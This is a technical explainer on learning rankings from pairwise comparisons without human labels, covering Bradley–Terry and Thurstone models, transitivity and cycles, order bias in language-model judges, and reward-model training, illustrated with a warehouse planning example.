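# Learning Preferences over Long-Horizon Outcomes from Unlabelled Pairwise Comparisons

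## Ranking long outcomes when no human does the comparing

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a ranking from comparisons. A system receives many pairs of items, with an answer for each pair about which is better, and learns to order items that nobody has compared. Developers use it when they can recognise what they want but cannot specify it with a formula, such as a helpful reply, a good summary or a simulated robot doing a backflip. In the best-known form, a person gives every answer. Researchers have since looked for ways to do without the person, and some of the things they want to rank are much longer, such as a year-long plan. How far anyone should trust a ranking made without human answers depends mostly on where the ordering comes from.

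### The vocabulary, and a warehouse

Suppose an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) runs a warehouse. It assigns robots, orders stock and schedules repairs, and the coming year could go in four ways. Each of these is an *outcome*, the term for whatever is being ranked. An outcome is usually a whole course of events, in this case everything that happens during the year and not just the state of the shelves on the last day. Each outcome has a *reward*, which is the gain on the task (such as orders shipped), and a *cost*, which is the harm, risk or expense it brings (such as injuries or broken goods).

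| Year | Reward | Cost | Reward minus twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 15 | 7 | 1 |

The last column holds the target value, which the warehouse's owners would endorse. For them, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward, so the target ordering is A, C, B, D. The agent does not see that column. It also has no easy pair to compare, because the year with more reward always has more cost, so every comparison depends on how much reward makes up for a unit of cost.

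Numbers like those in the last column are *utilities*. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when it is preferable. Only the order matters here, so 80, 60, 70 and 10 would work just as well. Reducing everything to one number raises a problem, though. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert argues that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing that the field came to treat as interchangeable. Costs come from control engineering and are physical and measurable, rewards are a signal for an algorithm to maximise, and preferences belong to people and shift with time and context. The warehouse example avoids this problem by stipulating the exchange rate.

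The table also hides how long a year is. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a *trajectory* as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$. The agent finds the warehouse in state $s_0$, takes action $a_0$, finds it in state $s_1$, and so on to the end. The number of steps, $H$, is the *horizon*. A *segment* is an unbroken stretch of a trajectory, such as one afternoon in March. If each step brings a reward $R(s_h, a_h)$, then the *return* of the whole trajectory is

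$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With one step a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward on the last day of the year counts for about 2.6 per cent of the same reward on the first day. The warehouse figures use $\gamma = 1$, so the 10 of year A is a plain total over the year, and its cost of 1 is a total of the same kind.

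A *verdict* is the answer to one comparison, whether or not a human gives it. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to score outcomes in a way that reproduces the verdicts.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the form of the human-labelled procedure that later work usually starts from. An agent plays a video game or controls a simulated robot, and a program selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A reward model then learns to score single steps so that the clip with the higher total tends to be the one the person chose. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a clip is chosen depends only on the difference between the two totals. Meanwhile, the agent trains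 by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The experiments used 700 human answers per task for the simulated robots and 5,500 per game for Atari, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which the researchers had no reward function.

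### Why leave the human out

The most obvious reason to do without human comparisons is cost. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about $36 (five hours at the American minimum wage), or less than a cent each. Labels for text cost much more, presumably in part because reading two replies takes longer than watching two clips. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair of chatbot replies costs $1.30, while a synthetic pair costs about one cent, including both generating the conversation and judging it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives an older estimate for pairs of summaries of $0.67 for a human verdict and $0.06 for a language model's.

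These prices are rough. The $1.30 is one project's reported crowdwork bill divided by the number of examples it produced, and it covers only annotators' labour. The 2023 figures leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000 and adds that buyers throw away much of the first batches, so the real gap may be wider than the gap in price per label. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic pairs matched or beat human ones at every budget where they trained on both. Human labels overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and then only on helpfulness and for two of the three language models. A language model did the grading in that study, and two of the study's authors checked the grader on just 50 comparisons per task, so the result deserves some caution.

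For outcomes like the warehouse years, length matters more than price. Christiano and colleagues found that once clips were long enough to follow, the time people needed to compare them grew roughly in proportion to their length. People took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each, which is two or three times the length of one clip. At that pace, a person would need more than two years to compare years A and B once. In practice, people would read a summary of each year and judge the summaries instead of the years themselves.

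Short clips were one way around this problem. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues switched to clips and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times the human time. But a person who sees two seconds of behaviour can tell little about what it leads to. Kaufmann and colleagues relay a related concern that people who mark progress and setbacks along a recording may focus on short-term actions that are easy to judge, and so fail to convey what they want over the long run.

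Some tasks are beyond human judgement altogether. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Human annotators got 60 per cent right on a sample of 100 test pairs. A language model trained on labels it had generated itself reached 80 per cent, as good as training on the true answers. This shows that human labels can hold a capable model back, but the researchers could measure the difference only because they knew who had written each post. There would be no such answer key for year-long plans that no person can evaluate, so it is hardest to check what replaces human verdicts in the cases where those verdicts help least.

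### Three things "unlabelled" can mean

Kaufmann and colleagues use "unlabelled" for a pair of trajectories that a person has not yet compared. The agent picks the pairs worth sending to a person. If no person will ever compare them, the word can describe three different arrangements.

The agent can compare the outcomes itself. Someone shows the warehouse agent descriptions of two years, asks which is better and records the reply. Six questions cover every pair among the four years. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 language models and 500 short written outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only one of the two options, and the researchers asked each question in both orders in case the order affected the reply. No answer key is needed, because the aim is to find out what the model prefers.

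A rule can also do the comparing. Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with a program in the person's place, which always chose the segment with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, with one exception where the humans did better. But such a program needs the true reward function, and anyone who has that needs comparisons only for testing. Rules that don't require it are more useful. The method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) injects random noise into an agent's behaviour and ranks the resulting trajectories by how much noise was added, assuming that more noise makes performance worse. Lambert describes a simpler case, in which a language model answers a request once with and once without an instruction such as "respond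 in all lowercase". Ordinary code can check which reply follows the instruction, and that reply wins.

All of these still depend on human judgement, because somebody chose the rule in advance. Any mistake in that choice affects every comparison. In the warehouse example, the rule "subtract twice the cost and take the larger result" would reproduce the target ordering exactly, but only because the example specifies the exchange rate.

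In the remaining arrangement, no one confirms any single answer, and the answers only have to be consistent with each other. For example, if A beats B, then B cannot beat A, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. An algorithm searches for a set of answers that meets rules like these. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took this approach because asking language models directly sometimes gave inconsistent rankings. It trained a probe, a small model that reads a larger model's internal activations, under the constraint that its comparisons be consistent across the whole set of items. The probe ranked at least as well as direct questions did. Wen and colleagues require only that the two answers about the same pair not contradict each other, and that a language model be able to predict each answer from all the others.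 Their method relies heavily on that language model, so it is not sharply distinct from using an agent that answers for itself.

Consistency alone is a weak demand. The human annotators in the blog experiment were perfectly consistent, and wrong 40 per cent of the time.

### Whose preference a verdict reports

When a language model does the comparing, the question "Which of these two years is better?" is also ambiguous. The model could answer with the year it would choose itself or with its guess at the year the owners would choose, and its single-letter reply doesn't show which.

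Mazeika and colleagues want to know what the model itself prefers. Their question ends "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and they warn against confusing a reward model that learned from human feedback with a language model's own values. Developers who train on AI feedback, meaning a language model's verdicts in place of human labels, instead want the model to estimate what people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers one reply to another with an AI proxy, which may match human judgement well or badly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the mismatch as bias, which is present whenever $\tilde{g}$, the process that generates the AI's verdicts, differs from $g$, the process that generates human ones.

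Bias in this sense is a fault only when the answer is meant as an estimate of someone else's preferences. If the warehouse agent reports that it prefers C to A, it has made no mistake about the owners, though they may dislike its preference. Careful wording helps to separate a model's own preference from its estimate of other people's, but can't guarantee that the two are separate. A language model learned mostly from human writing, so its "own" answer may draw on the same material as its guess about other people.

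An estimate also needs some information about what is being estimated. Wen and colleagues showed this with a test designed to be impossible. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and counted that one as better. The model learned only that it should judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. It had a notion of a good poem, but that notion didn't include this person's taste. Similarly, nothing about the pairs (10, 1) and (12, 3) reveals the owners' exchange rate, in which a unit of cost cancels exactly two units of reward. An agent that is to rank the years as the owners would must learn this rate from another source or guess it.

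Changing what the owners want can help tell the two readings apart. Suppose the owners announce that a unit of cost now cancels only half a unit of reward. Year A is then worth 9.5 and year B 10.5, so an agent that estimates the owners' wishes should switch from A to B. An agent that was reporting its own preference has no reason to switch, unless it prefers whatever the owners want, in which case the two readings are equivalent.

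## When pairwise verdicts add up to an ordering

Six verdicts cover every pair of the four warehouse years but may still not produce a ranking. The agent might have no answer for some pair, or its answers might form a cycle. Two conditions rule out these problems. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. When preferences over a finite set of outcomes meet both conditions, one number per outcome is enough to reproduce them, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

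### When the agent prefers neither

An agent that prefers neither of two outcomes may be *indifferent*, finding them equally good. Or the outcomes may be *incomparable* for it, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces some cases of incomparability to a lack of knowledge or reflection, which more thought could fix. Other cases may be permanent, such as its example of a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

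Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose the agent prefers neither year A nor year B, but prefers A⁺ to A, where A⁺ has the same cost as A and a reward of 11 instead of 10. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So if the agent doesn't prefer A⁺ to B, it was not indifferent between A and B.

Chang, in *The possibility of parity* (2002), used this argument to claim that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she called being "on a par". Espinoza objected in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". The dispute matters less for preference learning than for ethics, because on either view it would be a mistake to record the pair as an exact tie.

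The test only works if the agent can notice the improvement. The encyclopedia describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might call every neighbouring pair equal and still prefer the first cup to the last. This kind of indifference is not transitive, and a one-grain improvement would be too small for the test to work.

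Many experiments, including that of Mazeika and colleagues, also force a choice. Both indifference and incomparability can then show up as an even split over repeated questions, but the test still works if the experimenter looks at frequencies. Suppose each outcome has a fixed score and the agent's choices vary only because independent noise of the same kind disturbs every score. Then, whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half,

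$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$ beats $j$. The name for this condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A⁺ beats A 95 per cent of the time and A splits evenly with B, then A⁺ should beat B at least 95 per cent of the time. If it wins only 55 per cent, A and B were not simply tied.

### Cycles without any mistake

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot describe many of the preferences people actually have, even approximately, because it requires transitivity. In his best-known case, an agent judges options on three features and chooses whichever is better on two of them. Three other warehouse years show what can happen:

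| Year | Orders shipped (thousands) | Days without injury | Repairs done on time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 340 | 70 |
| Y | 800 | 320 | 90 |
| Z | 700 | 360 | 80 |

Year X beats year Y on orders and injuries, Y beats year Z on orders and repairs, and Z beats X on injuries and repairs, so the verdicts form a cycle. The agent has applied its rule correctly every time, but the rule counts how many features a year wins and ignores by how much. If the agent added up the features with fixed weights, the verdicts could not form a cycle, because each year would have a single total.

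Two features are enough to produce a cycle if the rule ignores small differences in reward. Suppose the agent picks the year with the lower cost unless the other year brings more than three extra units of reward. Among the original four years, A then beats B and B beats D, but D beats A because it brings five more units of reward. The remaining verdicts are that C beats A, B beats C and D beats C.

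It is unclear how often people's choices form cycles. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. Four transitive models explained their choices better than four models that allow cycles.

Pooling verdicts can also produce a cycle even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the years X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. May's case has the same structure, with features in place of judges, and the columns of the table above give exactly these three rankings.

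The voters may be repeated runs of one language model. Chawla and colleagues gave seven models four sets of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, American cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single set of noisy scores could explain. The violations persisted even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

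The researchers suggest that each model's answers mix several internally consistent orderings, and a statistical model built on this idea often predicted unseen answers better than one with a single ordering. But comparing options over several features, as in May's case, can also cause cycles. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also seemed to require almost five orderings, even though there is only one right answer. At least some of the orderings are therefore probably systematic errors rather than different sets of values.

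### Telling noise from a cycle

The simplest way to check what caused a cycle is to repeat the comparisons. A cycle caused by a stray answer should disappear in most repetitions, while one caused by a rule like May's will return. Repetition is less informative for a language model set to always give its most likely answer, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes too. Experimenters therefore also change the wording, the labels of the options and, most importantly, the order of the options.

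Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how much a model's verdict depends on which text it sees first. Six language models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, judging each pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 80 per cent of pairs. Its consistency was 66 per cent for the quarter of pairs that human ratings placed closest together and 96 per cent for the quarter furthest apart. When its verdict changed with the order, it nearly always chose the first text on the school texts and the second on the essays, so no fixed correction for order would have worked on both.

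If a flipped verdict counts as a tie, none of the six models produced a strict cycle. Most of the remaining violations were like the coffee cups, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. The weakest model, Gemma-3-4B, gave consistent verdicts on only 22 per cent of pairs of school texts, yet its ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 per cent. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart. Its correlation with consistency over all pairs was 0.56, which could have been chance. Twelve points are few, and all the texts came from schools, but the result makes sense because confusing the top with the bottom changes a ranking far more than confusing two neighbours.

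The order in which replies are presented doesn't explain all intransitivity. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two older models to compare replies from triples of chatbots, twice in each order, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were of similar quality. Some of these violations occurred even when every verdict stayed the same after the replies were swapped. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions.

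Those last figures are close to what coin flips would produce. Three outcomes can be compared pairwise in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random answers make a quarter of triples cyclic on average. The standard test, by Kendall and Babington Smith, compares the observed number of cyclic triples with the number expected by chance. R Documentation's *circular {eba}*, the manual page for software that runs the test, also lists a coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the ratio of the observed number of cyclic triples to the largest possible number.

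With only a few outcomes, the number of cyclic triples is weak evidence of whether an agent is following a rule or choosing at random. The warehouse agent that ignored small differences in reward produced two cyclic triples out of four, the most possible with four outcomes, but deciding all six comparisons by coin flip would also produce two with probability 3/8. Only repeating the comparisons would show that the agent was following a rule.

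Fewer cycles also don't necessarily mean better judgement. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step made its verdicts less dependent on presentation order but more often intransitive. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise reports more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, even though the verdicts became more accurate.

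### How many comparisons a ranking takes

A set of $n$ outcomes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study therefore form 124,750 pairs, which require twice as many questions if the agent sees each pair in both orders. If the agent's preferences are transitive, most of these comparisons can be skipped, because A must beat C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Sorting algorithms use this property to order the outcomes with only about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, or roughly 4,500 for 500 outcomes.

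Using fewer comparisons makes each error more damaging. Suppose an agent has already ranked 15 years and wants to insert a new one that belongs in second place. An efficient method compares it with the year in the middle, then with the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. If the new year wrongly loses to the eighth, the search moves to the bottom half. The new year then correctly beats the twelfth, tenth and ninth, but it ends up in ninth place because the search never returns to the top half. If the agent had compared the new year with all 15 and ranked by number of wins, the same error would only have tied it with the year below. Sorting also hides cycles. If A beats B and B beats D, a sorting algorithm will place A above D without comparing them, even if D would have won.

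Comparing everything with one fixed baseline takes even fewer comparisons, $n-1$, but relies even more on transitivity. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots this way, using each in turn as the baseline, only 20 per cent of them kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of chatbots gave a ranking slightly closer to human votes (the rank correlation rose from 0.950 to 0.964 after a correction for the length of replies). They did almost as well by matching each new chatbot with about $\log_2 n$ opponents near its estimated level and updating the estimate as results came in. Each match averaged verdicts over many instructions, so an early mistake was much less likely than with a single question about two year-long plans.

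### What to do with cyclic verdicts

One option is to find the ordering that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, measured inconsistency by the number of verdicts this ordering contradicts instead of by the number of cyclic triples. For the warehouse agent that ignored small differences, that number is one. Both of its cycles contain the verdict that A beats B, and reversing it leaves the ordering B, D, C, A. Trying every ordering is feasible for four outcomes, which have 24 orderings, but ten outcomes have more than 3.6 million, so larger problems usually need approximations.

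The owners' ordering, however, was A, C, B, D. The agent's original verdicts agreed with it on two of the six pairs, and the repair reversed one of those two. It moved the owners' favourite year to last place because that made the verdicts consistent with the least change. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to remove intransitive comparisons from a language-model judge's training data. This should help when the cycles come from scattered noise, but it carries the same risk when most of the verdicts share a bias.

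The alternative is to keep the pairwise verdicts and give up the ranking. A policy can still use the verdicts, for instance by choosing at random among X, Y and Z so that no single year beats the random choice more often than not. But none of the three years is best. Philosophers often add that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays ten cents for each swap. After three trades she has her original stamp back and 30 cents less. This argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades, so it is weaker against an agent that remembers them.

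### What choices between lotteries add

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether C is nearly as good as A or far worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to recover this information from choices between *lotteries*, in which chance decides which outcome occurs. Their theorem requires preferences over lotteries to be complete and transitive, and adds two further axioms, where $L \succ M$ means that the agent prefers $L$ to $M$:

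- **Continuity.** If $L \succ M \succ N$, there is some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $M$ and a lottery that gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise.
- **Independence.** If $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ for every $N$ and every $p$ above zero. Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change the preference.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance of outcome $x_i$. The function $u$ is unique except for its scale and zero point, so it can be replaced only by a function of the form $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$.

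In the warehouse example, we can set the utility of D, the worst year, to 0 and that of A, the best, to 1. The owners then choose between C for certain and a gamble between A and D. If the target values of 8, 7, 6 and 1 for A, C, B and D also govern how the owners treat risk, they will be indifferent when the chance of A is $(7-1)/(8-1)$, or about 86 per cent. So C has a utility of 0.86, and by the same method B has 0.71. Owners with values of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would rank the years identically, so no number of ordinary comparisons among the four years could distinguish them from the first group. But they would prefer the gamble to C once the chance of A passed about 2 per cent.

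Some orderings violate continuity. Suppose the owners always choose the lower expected cost and use reward only to break ties. They prefer A⁺ to A, and A to D. Because D costs more than A, a gamble between A⁺ and D is worse than A if it has any chance of D, so no probability makes the owners indifferent between the gamble and A. We can still assign numbers that rank four years for such owners. But when cost and reward both vary continuously, no ordinary utility function can represent the absolute priority of cost over reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits this result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

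Preference-learning systems seldom use comparisons between lotteries. They usually estimate how much better one outcome is than another from how often it is chosen over the other, which requires an assumption about the source of the noise in the verdicts.

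## From an ordering to a score with the Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption about this noise is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Outcomes with equal scores each win half the time. An outcome that is one unit ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is two units ahead wins 88 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives

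$$r_i - r_j = \log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)},$$

so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a smaller unit, so a gap of 1 here is about 174 Elo points.

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Zermelo gave each player a positive "playing strength" $\gamma_i$ and set player $i$'s chance of beating player $j$ at $\gamma_i / (\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. This is the same model with $\gamma_i = e^{r_i}$, and it works like a raffle in which each player holds $\gamma_i$ tickets.

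### Two kinds of noise

One way to arrive at the formula is to assume, as with strong stochastic transitivity, that noise disturbs fixed scores and the higher result wins. Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with noise drawn from a normal distribution. If the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation $s$ for every outcome, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

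where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, gives the Bradley–Terry formula instead.

It is hard to tell from the comparer's verdicts whether Bradley–Terry or Thurstone's model fits better. Suppose year A beats year C 73 per cent of the time, and C beats year B 73 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats B 88 per cent of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 89 per cent, a difference too small to detect with a hundred comparisons. The models disagree more about outcomes that are far apart. If A beat C 95 per cent of the time and C beat B equally often, B should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone's model. More general versions of Thurstone's model let the noise differ between outcomes, which helps if the comparer finds some outcomes harder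 to judge than others.

### Fitting the scores

In practice, the scores are unknown and the verdicts are known. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$. If the verdicts are independent of each other once the scores are given, the probability of the whole record is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, and its logarithm is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

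Fitting the model usually means finding the scores that make this *log-likelihood* as large as possible. Since the derivative of $\log \sigma(x)$ is $1 - \sigma(x)$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ w_{ij} - n_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j) \right],$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the comparer judged $i$ against $j$. At the best fit this derivative is zero, so each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The formula also shows what a single verdict does. If the current scores gave the winner a chance $p$, the verdict pushes the winner up in proportion to $1 - p$ and the loser down by the same amount, so an upset moves the scores more than an expected result. Elo ratings change in this way after every game, and a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent (improvement in small steps,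 one piece of data at a time) on the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

The Bradley–Terry model can be fitted as an ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison becomes a row of data with $+1$ in the column for the outcome shown first, $-1$ in the column for the other and zeros elsewhere. The regression predicts whether the first outcome wins, and its coefficients are the scores. An added constant term measures the advantage of being shown first, although Brocai and Becker's results suggest fitting a separate constant for each task.

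### Three years that fit, and three that don't

Suppose the warehouse agent compares each pair among years A, B and C a hundred times. A beats C in 73 comparisons, C beats B in 73, and A beats B in 88. The log-odds are $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$ for the first two pairs and $\log(88/12) \approx 1.99$ for the third. The first two log-odds add up almost exactly to the third, so scores of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B fit. The owners valued A at 8, C at 7 and B at 6, which gives the same differences. An agent that shared the owners' values, and whose choices varied as the model assumes, would typically produce counts like these.

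Now suppose A beats B in only 50 comparisons and nothing else changes. The first two gaps still put A about 2 units ahead of B, but the third puts them level. No scores can match all three gaps, so the fitted gap between A and B falls between 0 and 2. The table shows the result for this case and some others, with the scores shifted to add up to zero.

| Times A beat B (of 100) | Scores of A, C, B | Predicted: A beats C, and C beats B | Predicted: A beats B |
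|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1.00, 0, −1.00 | 73% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.31, 0, −0.31 | 58% | 65% |
| 40 | 0.17, 0, −0.17 | 54% | 59% |
| 27 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |

With 50 wins, every prediction is wrong by 15 percentage points, although each year's predicted win total is exactly right. With 40, the fit predicts the wrong winner for A against B. With 27, the verdicts form a cycle in which each year beats one of the others 73 per cent of the time, and the fit gives all three the same score. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the agent was indifferent, although it had a clear favourite in every pair.

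Fang and colleagues explain this limitation by counting parameters. Every pair of outcomes has its own probability, but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters for $n$ outcomes, or 499 for the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. Having so few parameters lets the model make predictions for pairs that nobody has compared, but it also prevents the model from representing a cycle.

### From a table of scores to a reward model

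A table of scores is no help with a year that was not in the comparisons. To score new outcomes, developers replace the table with a reward model $r_\phi(x)$, which works from a description of the outcome. They train it to minimise the same log-likelihood with the sign reversed, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x^+) - r_\phi(x^-)\big)\right],$$

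where $x^+$ is the winner and $x^-$ the loser. This is the standard loss for reward models. For language models, $x$ is a request together with a reply. For Christiano and colleagues, $x$ was a clip and its score a sum over steps, which causes problems of its own when the trajectories are long.

This loss needs only a winner and a loser, whether a person, a program or the agent itself chose between them. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, demonstrated the procedure without human judgments. They generated 32,768 pairs of numbers between −10 and 10, and a formula chose a winner from each pair with odds given by a two-humped curve. A small network trained on these choices recovered the curve. They also show that, in general, if the comparer follows the assumed choice rule, the best possible reward function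 is the logarithm of the comparer's "implicit preference distribution", plus a constant. Under that assumption, a reward function trained on a language model's choices recovers the language model's distribution, even if the developers wanted it to represent something else.

If a comparer reversed every verdict, the best table of scores would be the original one with every sign changed, and the loss would be the same. A low loss therefore shows that the scores reproduce the verdicts, but it is not evidence that the verdicts were right.

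Mixing comparers causes a different problem. Suppose half the verdicts come from people who choose A over D 95 per cent of the time, and half from a model that chooses D over A just as often. The pooled verdicts split evenly, so the fit gives the two years the same score. It may be possible to separate the comparers afterwards, but it is easier to record who gave each verdict in the first place. Fang and colleagues report a proof that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry comparers is almost always recoverable in principle when there are at least five outcomes and the data cover every pair. Much remains unproved for larger mixtures.

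### What the verdicts leave open

The verdicts depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the example as well as 8, 7 and 6, or −100, −101 and −102. Software picks one set by convention, for instance the one that adds up to zero. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and a negative score doesn't show that an outcome is bad.

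For a reward model, the additive constant can be different in every context. Language-model developers compare replies to the same request, so the loss would not change if the network added 5 to the scores of all replies to one request and subtracted 5 from those of all replies to another. If the warehouse agent compares only plans that begin from the same stock and the same robots, we can't tell from its verdicts whether a good plan for a badly equipped warehouse is better than a poor plan for a well-equipped one. A network will still score both plans, but which one scores higher depends on how the network happens to generalise.

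The same thing happens with any groups of outcomes that the agent never compares with each other. If the agent compares A with C and B with D, but never compares an outcome from one pair with an outcome from the other, adding the same amount to the scores of B and D doesn't change the fit. Putting all the outcomes on one scale requires a connected *comparison graph*, where a chain of compared pairs links every outcome to every other.

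Even a connected graph may not give finite scores. If A wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the best score is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that the scores are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group has beaten some outcome in the other. When this condition fails, statisticians can keep the scores finite by adding a penalty for large scores or a prior belief about where the scores should lie.

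The basic model also does not allow ties, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes, although some extensions do. Without such an extension, analysts often count a tie as half a win for each side, which can make incomparable outcomes look equally good.

### Distances that come from noise

In the worked example, we could estimate the size of A's lead over B only because B won 12 of the comparisons. A comparer that always gives the same verdict on a pair provides no such information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction for comparisons between trajectories. Noiseless verdicts reveal only the order of the returns, while verdicts with Boltzmann noise, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes, also reveal how far apart the returns are. Many other kinds of noise do not reveal this.

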